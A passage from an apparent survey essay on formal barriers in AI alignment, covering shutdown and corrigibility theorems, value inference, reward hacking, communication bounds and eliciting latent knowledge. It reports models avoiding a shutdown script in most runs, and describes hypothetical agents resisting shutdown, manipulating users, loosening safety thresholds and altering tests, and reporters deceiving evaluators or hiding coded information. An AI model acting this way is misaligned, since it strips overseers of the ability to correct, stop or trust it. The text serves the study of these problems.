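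This appeal to evidence draws on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behavior. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that the incentive to obey can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions the AI considers possible. Soares and colleagues had given an exaggerated example of an agent that is certain it should maximize people's internal satisfaction but unsure how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

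In the off-switch game, an assistant can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to approve its plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the human and the assistant have different information, and finds that the assistant can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when it shares the human's goals perfectly. Giving either player more information can make the assistant wait more often or less often.

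Thorstad is right that the First Theorem doesn't predict how an agent will respond to an urgent, well-explained request. But an agent that obeys because it has learned what people want is least dependable when it is wrong about what they want, which is when people most need a shutdown button.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream might choose between them at random. They might still choose at random when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

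POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. The First Theorem does not apply to this agent, because the agent has no preference between longer and shorter trajectories.

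Thornley's argument that such an agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown starts from the premise that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that give every possible length some probability. Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference among a set of outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes five flavors equally won't pay for a better chance of getting one of them.

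Together with a version of POST for lotteries, this implies Neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips and has to give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
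| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown is better for both. More generally, Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. The proof assumes that the agent never picks an option it ranks below another available one. Thornley expects such a way of allowing shutdown to exist almost always, since effort spent on resistance can't go toward the agent's goals.

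The agent can still be useful because it can invest. It treats its chances of running for each length of time as fixed, and maximizes expected utility given those chances. To train agents like this, Thornley and coauthors give them less reward when they repeatedly choose the same length. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues got near-optimal results with this method in gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which agents collect coins.

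The proposal has several weaknesses:

- Neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose honest work earns a user $1 now, and theft earns $2 but brings a 99% chance of shutdown. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work has a 99% chance of survival, so it is worth about $100 on average, while theft is worth about $3. A neutral agent steals, because $2 beats $1 and $102 beats $101. Thornley replies that we can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid crime. That works only if the first bad choice does limited damage.
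- They can manage the news. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown for it if a coin toss goes well. This raises the average payoff of the runs that last to the end from 2.5 to about 3.3, so the agent builds the robot. Thornley points out that it must be able to commit itself beforehand, since after the toss it would no longer pay to resist.
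- Survival can be evidence of power. If an agent thinks that successfully resisting would show it can make 10 paperclips at the next step instead of 2, resistance looks better for the longer run, and Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley argues that the agent would then put very little effort into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.
- New agents may not be neutral. Thornley expects an agent that wants helpers to copy itself, because copying is easy and the copies will also be neutral. This is a plausible forecast, but it isn't a proof that the fourth condition of 2015 holds.

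Thorstad adds that neutrality makes agents forgo large gains. In one gridworld, a button extends a game from two steps to five and brings another coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the proposal aims to produce agents that won't give anything up to run longer, and their overseers can extend the run themselves. The theft example shows a more serious problem, because the agent harms the interests of the person it works for.

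### Ranked utilities

Another approach keeps complete preferences but ranks the agent's goals, so that no gain in performance can make up for a loss of human control. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five scores, called utility heads, in this order:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
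3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for actions that change which other goals are achievable, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task reward: ordinary usefulness, which must stay between −B and B for some fixed number B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five terms. With B = 1 and a penalty of at least 0.5 for any incautious action, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting gains 20 points on deference, and truthfulness, caution and the task reward together can offset at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points.

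Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, every optimal agent waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does its task as well as possible. This covers four of the five conditions from 2015. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, with a bound on the probability of violations.

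The one-round guarantee also tolerates small errors. For the weights above, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2·(p + 4m), where p is how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal and m is the largest error in its learned utility function. If both are 0.01, the bound is 16%, even though the total score can vary by 46 points. Wider gaps between the weights can lower the bound, but larger weights also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

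The main limit is that m is a maximum over every possible history, so someone who trains the deference score on examples would need to know that it is nearly right even in situations nobody has tried. Thornley's worry about training an aversion to button manipulation applies directly here, because the deference score makes the agent care about its own attempts to avoid oversight. Nayebi's weights address the risk that such an aversion is too weak, but it could still be too narrow.

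The agent also waits for approval before every action, which could be slow, and approval helps only if the human is alert. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that an attacker has altered, and no procedure can determine for every altered agent whether it is safe.

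To motivate the design, Nayebi proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, shutdown is worth 0, some catastrophes earn positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum forever. If the normal maximum is 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, honest work is worth at most 10, while tampering is worth at least 18.

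The result depends more on these assumptions about the reward than on the reward being a single number. Nayebi's own weighted sum is also a single number, and it succeeds because it rewards waiting for approval, which the flawed rewards in the negative result don't encourage enough.

Strictly ranked goals, where no amount of a lower goal can outweigh a higher one, have non-Archimedean utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need both incomplete preferences and this kind of ranking, so the two approaches may work better together.

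### How far the likeness to relativization goes

Strictly speaking, Thornley's results are impossibility theorems, because they show that no agent can satisfy certain conditions and also reliably leave the button alone. They work like barrier theorems if we treat a way of designing agents as the technique class. The conditions then correspond to the axioms for relativizing proofs, because they capture how a large family of designs works and a successful design must violate at least one of them. Thornley used the results this way, first identifying completeness as a condition that might be dropped and then building a proposal that drops it.

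Thornley's theorems are less like barrier theorems when it comes to explaining past failures, because they don't cover utility indifference, the best-known failed attempt. As Thornley notes, its correcting term makes the agent violate Option Set Independence. Utility indifference failed because of faults that Soares and colleagues found, which the later theorems don't explain. There have also been far fewer attempts to solve the shutdown problem than to prove P ≠ NP, so a lack of effort could explain much of the slow progress.

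No one has shown that trained models belong to the class either. Developers train a network and observe how it behaves rather than writing its utility function, and nothing guarantees that the result has complete or even stable preferences. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect training to shutdown by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. For every such function that favors shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that don't, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad objects that training doesn't work like this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one.

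Experiments so far don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models learned, partway through a set of math problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Google DeepMind researchers explained exactly how to allow the shutdown, the three models they tested stopped resisting entirely.

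Such a strong dependence on wording suggests that the models were unclear about which instruction took priority, more than it suggests a fixed preference for staying on. But it doesn't show that their preferences are incomplete. A direct test would find pairs of tasks, one short and one long, between which a model chooses at random, and then slightly improve one task in each pair. If the model always chose the improved task, it would be behaving as completeness requires. If it kept choosing at random, Thornley's Second and Third Theorems would not apply to it.

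## Value specification: what behavior and limited communication cannot reveal

Value specification is the problem of stating or inferring what people want precisely enough for an AI system to pursue it. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot reveal these goals, even to someone who can perfectly predict what a person will do in every situation. Of the results about value specification, this theorem is the closest to a barrier.

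### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose Ana can have tea or coffee and always takes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior with two components. A reward function R assigns a value to each option, and a planner p turns a reward function into choices. The planner contains all of Ana's skill, biases and mistakes. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit what she does:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Ana's choice | Best drink to give Ana |
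|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The third planner fits any reward function, which is enough to prove the basic theorem that for every behavior and every reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function.

Watching Ana in more cafés doesn't help, because a planner that picks the lowest reward behaves everywhere like a rational planner with the rewards reversed. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behavior that each planner has to account for.

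An assistant that orders for Ana has no safe choice. If it orders the wrong drink, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it flips a coin, she gets 0 on average, a loss of 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if any reward function is possible, no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Many curves pass through the same ten points, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether preferring simplicity would also work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

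1. Applying p to R gives the person's behavior. A program for any correct explanation therefore becomes a program for the behavior once we add a short instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior.
2. We can also turn a program for the behavior into an explanation by adding a short instruction. One such explanation is that the planner ignores rewards and always produces this behavior. Another is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and picks the highest reward.
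3. These empty explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward only takes two minus signs. If (p, R) is a simple explanation, then (−p, −R) is nearly as simple.

The true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price was due to bias. Judgments about this vary between cultures, and even within one person over time, so the behavior doesn't seem to contain the information.

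Armstrong and Mindermann present this last point as a conjecture. Even without it, Step 4 shows that simplicity can't distinguish Ana's preferences from their exact opposite. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

A wrong explanation can change the assistant's choice even if the assistant assigns it a low probability. Suppose leaving Ana alone is worth 10 points, but the assistant could manipulate her into craving something that is easy to supply. It assigns a 1% probability to the explanation that satisfying the craving is what she really wants, in which case manipulating her is worth 1,000 points. Otherwise, manipulating her is worth 5. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01·1,000 + 0.99·5 = 14.95 points, so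 the assistant chooses that over leaving her alone.

### What modest assumptions restore

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

Suppose Ana takes tea on 90 mornings out of 100. A standard model called noisy rationality sets the odds of tea over coffee at e^(βd), where d is how much more she values tea and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that βd is about 2.2, so she prefers tea if β is positive and coffee if β is negative. To conclude that she prefers tea, we only have to assume that she picks the option she values more often than the other one, which few people would dispute.

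This assumption is less reliable when mistakes are systematic. If a display at the counter tempts Ana into buying coffee on 90 mornings out of 100, and she regrets it every time, the same model implies that she prefers coffee. Modest assumptions can therefore produce a wrong answer, and correcting it takes a further assumption about how displays affect people.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which fits two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want the money and be relying on the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence.

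If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when her chances are bad. But we would first need to know what the algorithm's variables refer to, which is harder to find out for a brain than for a labeled computer program.

The theorem works much like relativization. The two oracles of 1975 satisfy the same axioms, but P equals NP relative to one and not the other. In this theorem, two people with opposite preferences behave identically, so any method that uses only behavior must be wrong about at least one of them. The technique class consists of all such methods, including those that favor short explanations.

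The theorem explains less about why progress has been slow. Practical methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, already assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. This assumption puts them outside the class of methods the theorem covers, so their failures need another explanation.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Even a designer who knows what people want will usually give an AI system a simplified version of it, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. In one case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course.

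In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward cannot be hacked. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward when a system follows policy π, a rule for choosing actions, and let J₂(π) be the same for the proxy. The proxy is hackable if two available policies π and π′ satisfy J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so a change of policy that improves the proxy score can never reduce the true one.

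The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean. Leaving out the kitchen is harmless here because its 1 point never outweighs a point that the proxy counts.

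This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.6 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy score but the lower true score, so the same proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are available, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies equally, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions rank policies differently, and neither is constant, there is a direction in which one rises while the other falls. The proxy is hackable on any set of policies that leaves room for a small step in that direction. Even the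 set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones leave enough room.

For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, a nontrivial unhackable proxy exists. The set is finite in practice, because any digital computer can represent only finitely many policies. But the proof constructs the proxy by starting from the true reward and changing it gradually until two policies with different values become tied, so a designer would need to know the true reward to use this method.

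This theorem rules out finding a proxy that is safe under every kind of optimization, which is a very strict guarantee. One pair of misranked policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict", and note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, though a policy that did so would count against its proxy. Designers can still restrict the policies, limit the optimization or test the resulting policy before using it.

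### Weaker guarantees and the information in a proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) replaced the strict definition with one that compares a system with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable only if optimizing it gives less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room half the time, for an average of 1.5 points. Optimizing the proxy for the attic and bedroom gives at least 2 points, so this proxy is not hackable under the new definition, even if the robot can act at random.

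Positive results are possible under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own conditions, that the best policy for a reward repaired with feedback does at least as well as the reference policy. So the 2022 theorem excludes only the strictest guarantee and leaves room for weaker ones that are still useful.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that evaluates only outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its objective rewards keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so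 that its code still passes.

In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is safe with probability s and attainable with probability a, all independently. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which outcomes are attainable. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a)·[v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets is roughly the cost of pointing to one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy needs many backups.

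If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and we want a 50% chance of safety, the bracket is about 4 and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

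These estimates matter more than the theorem, and they are hard to check. The model also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences have much more structure, so a real proxy might need far fewer bits.

Another of their theorems shows that limiting how far the agent optimizes helps. Under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, some proxy and level of optimization together do better than acting with no information. The bound therefore applies only to agents that optimize a fixed, outcome-based objective as far as they can. It doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

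### The cost of reaching agreement

People don't have to specify everything in advance if they can communicate with an AI system as it works. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication this takes. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, each with D possible states of the world. Every task has an objective that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents may start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they exchange messages and update rationally. They agree when, on every task, any two agents' estimates of the objective differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

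Nayebi's general result is that agreement takes at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. This holds for any protocol, even if the agents have unlimited computing power.

We can work this out by hand for one task and two agents. A person and an AI each know a private number, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. They have to agree on the average to within 0.01 at least 90% of the time. Once we fix the AI's own number and the messages, its estimate of the person's number is also fixed, and it can be off by at most 0.02 in either direction. Each possible message from the person therefore works for at most 4% of the possible numbers. Four bits allow 16 messages, which cover at most 64%, so the person must send at least five bits.

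At five bits each, a million separate values would take five million bits, about as much data as a long novel. Specifying the values becomes impossible only when their number is exponentially large. If each of 2^100 states needed its own objective, the specification would take about 6·10^30 bits.

The N² factor is less certain. The proof in Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds up the bits needed by every pair of agents. With 100 agents, 4,950 pairs at five bits each need 24,750 bits. But in the problem used in the proof, where the objective is half the sum of everyone's private numbers, the agents can all send rounded numbers to a coordinator who sends back the total. That takes fewer than 3,200 bits, because one message can serve many pairs. The number of values is the more important limit, as Nayebi also argues in the blog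 post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, since AI systems need to agree with people more than with one another.

For a narrower class of protocols, the bound also grows with the number of states, D. In these protocols, each bit shifts the odds between any two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first work out a common starting belief. The bound is on the order of M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million states, so with ν = 0.1 the term Dν is about 105,000, while log₂(1/ε) is below 7 for ε = 0.01.

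Agents with limited computing power may do worse. If they estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, they can need about a million samples to find a disagreement about a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi's conclusion that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces goes further than the theorem, which constructs a difficult case for one family of protocols and concerns differences in belief, not what a system does when it optimizes a reward. The paper's running time for two such agents far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, but this is an upper bound for one protocol, and a better one could be much faster.

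Nayebi advises aligning AI systems on a small set of values that people can agree on, such as the five ranked goals in the corrigibility proposal, and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. This is sensible, but the bound on M supports it only weakly, because thousands of values would still take little communication.

These results are lower bounds on the resources required, like the bounds on circuit size in complexity theory. They are not barriers, because they don't exclude any method. Nayebi also proves that rational agents always reach agreement, after at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The results assume that the agents report their beliefs honestly, so they don't cover an AI that tells people what they expect to hear.

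### When the values themselves conflict

Communication can't help if the values are inconsistent. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations of different sizes. One of them starts from four conditions that most people find plausible:

- Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
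- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with good lives doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for all of them to have an equal level slightly above the lower one.
- Egalitarian dominance: of two equally large populations without inequality, the one with higher welfare is better.

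Let A be a population of 1,000 people with welfare 100, and suppose that A meets the quality condition. If we raise their welfare to 101 and add a million people with welfare 1, the resulting population is no worse than A. If a million is enough for inequality aversion to apply, a population where all 1,001,000 people have welfare 2 is at least as good as that one, and a population where they all have welfare 3 is better still. So the large population with welfare 3 is better than A. But if lives at welfare 3 are barely worth living, the quality condition implies that A is at least as good as that population. These conclusions contradict each other, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

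Eckersley argues that learning values from people doesn't avoid this. If the learned objective ranks every pair of outcomes, it has to violate one of the conditions, whatever data it came from. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open, either by using an incomplete ranking, as Thornley's shutdown proposal also does, or by assigning probabilities to different rankings.

An incomplete ranking must leave more than one comparison open. If we are unsure only whether A is better than the large population with welfare 3, the other steps still imply an answer. Eckersley proves that at least two of the conditions must be uncertain. The system then needs a rule for choosing between options it can't compare. It could ask a person, choose at random or do nothing, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

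This impossibility theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't rule out any particular way of learning values. Many philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions, usually quality. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. A hospital committee that ranked every possible use of its budget by how each use would affect the number and welfare of future people would also violate one of the conditions.

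## Eliciting latent knowledge: a counterexample that defeats many proposals

Nayebi's bounds on communication assume that AI systems report their beliefs honestly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. They found a flaw in each of their own proposals, mostly by describing a model that reports what people would believe instead of what is true. A 2026 theorem confirms the core of this counterexample but covers far fewer methods than the counterexample has defeated.

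### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief. The system plans in three steps:

1. A trained model, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
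2. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. The system searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating, and carries them out.

People can't follow the more complicated action sequences, so their ratings depend on the video. They would therefore rate replacing the diamond with a convincing fake, or putting a picture of it in front of the camera, as highly as protecting it. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the system would search for plans that fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people staying ahead of that search.

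The predictor probably has the missing information. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a swap, it has to take the swap into account somewhere in its calculations. The idea is therefore to add a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

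Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally. They count a wrong answer as a failure only in clear cases, where the question is about something concrete, the model can predict how people use the words in it, and the model denies that an event happened while correctly predicting its visible effects.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, in the hope that it also answers harder questions truthfully. To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which influence which, plus the probabilities needed to infer some variables from others. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person's might record whether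 the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country.

The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the matching human category, so its answer reflects the information in the predictor. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
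|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No reliable label | Gone | In the vault |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which the training data leaves out because nobody could label it reliably. Careless labeling makes things worse. If 10 of 10,000 training examples contain perfect fakes that people label "in the vault", the human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10.

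### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues search for a better strategy by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world where it could fail, including how the predictor works there and which bad reporter training might find. The builder can object that this world is inconsistent, or that training would still find the direct translator. If neither objection holds, the builder has to start again.

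A single possible world, however unlikely, is enough to defeat a strategy. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning. The game also lets people test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

The builder first tries to get better labels by having a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. Observers who check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 see nothing wrong, but the operator can supply the right label. This penalizes a reporter that simulates the observers, but not one that simulates a person who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter still fails when the AI uses an effect that nobody knows about, such as a transistor quirk that corrupts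 the camera's memory.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and that methods for supervising them, such as debate, work as intended. Even then, people might need far more computation to learn by doing science what the predictor learns in training through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. In that case, a reporter that simulates people as well informed as the available computation allows will match every label and still miss some tampering.

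The builder can also search directly for the model of the world that would best help people predict the videos, and have people adopt it. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a room. People could then predict what the camera will show without knowing how to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching such different sets of concepts "ontology identification", and much of their research focuses on it.

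### Penalties on the simulator

Some version of the human simulator gets a perfect score no matter how good the labels are. The builder can instead look at how a reporter computes its answers and penalize any computation that only the simulator should need.

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate some concepts in the predictor. This suggests penalizing complexity. Suppose the human model takes a billion bits to specify and locating the diamond takes a million, so the penalty favors the direct translator. Only the second number depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, or in terms that no person has thought of, locating the diamond might take two billion bits, and the penalty would favor the simulator.

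A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion every time, while the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But the predictor's size is a problem here too. If it has 10^13 variables, a translator that reads one in a thousand of them takes 10 billion steps, and simulating a person might take fewer.

The builder could add harder questions to the training data, so that the simulator would need more computation to answer them. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are too hard for either reporter, so they give the translator no advantage. The data would need questions that are hard to work out from the video but easy to look up in the predictor, and people would still have to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a data set exists, and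 they considered this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the center opened the game to everyone. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a good strategy. By mid-January the center had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals. The center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

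An entry could win a prize by dealing with every counterexample that the center had already listed, so winning did not mean solving ELK. The center described the main families of entries, which covered about 90% of them, along with their counterexamples. Three of them were:

- **Usefulness to another AI.** A second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward if this works. True answers should carry more information about that state than guesses based on the video. But a reporter could also send information in code, through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.
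- **Continuity.** Suppose a thief raises a screen with a false picture on it in one second, then tries again in half a second, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen takes 1/512 of a second, and the camera misses it. The human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "in the vault", although the world has hardly changed, so one could penalize such jumps. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the text and a large change in meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump too.
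- **Reading less of the predictor.** The translator needs the diamond's location and the simulator needs the video, so one could penalize a reporter for each variable it reads. But imagine a thief who first tampers with the camera undetectably and steals the diamond only later, if at all. The tampering alone determines that people will think the diamond is safe, so a bad reporter can stop reading there, while an honest one has to read on.

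### How far this is a barrier

The case against relying on human labels alone is a short argument:

1. Let T be the set of questions, each about a particular situation, that people can judge correctly. All the training labels come from T.
2. On T, whatever a person would conclude is true. If the model knows the truth there as well, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the labeled answer every time.
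3. Any score that depends only on answers to questions in T is therefore the same for both reporters.
4. Outside T there are situations where they disagree and the human simulator is wrong.
5. So a method that chooses a reporter only by its score on T cannot guarantee the direct translator.

The argument has the same form as the relativization barrier, with two reporters in place of two oracles. It also resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's case of people who behave identically but have opposite preferences. But the two reporters give different answers outside T, and anyone who examined the diamond closely enough could find out which was right. People can't, however, do this for every question that matters.

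Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of this counterexample in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world, the agent's answers and its reward as a network of variables that influence one another. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable, and an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Then a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

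Predictable mistakes by the evaluator during training have a stronger effect. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the diamond in a video is gone, but a 90% chance that the evaluator will believe it is still there. Answering "still there" earns the reward 90% of the time, and "gone" only 10%. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest in such cases.

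The theorem about a perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title suggests. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training might produce either agent, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely, and it doesn't apply if the training favors honest agents. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology identification.

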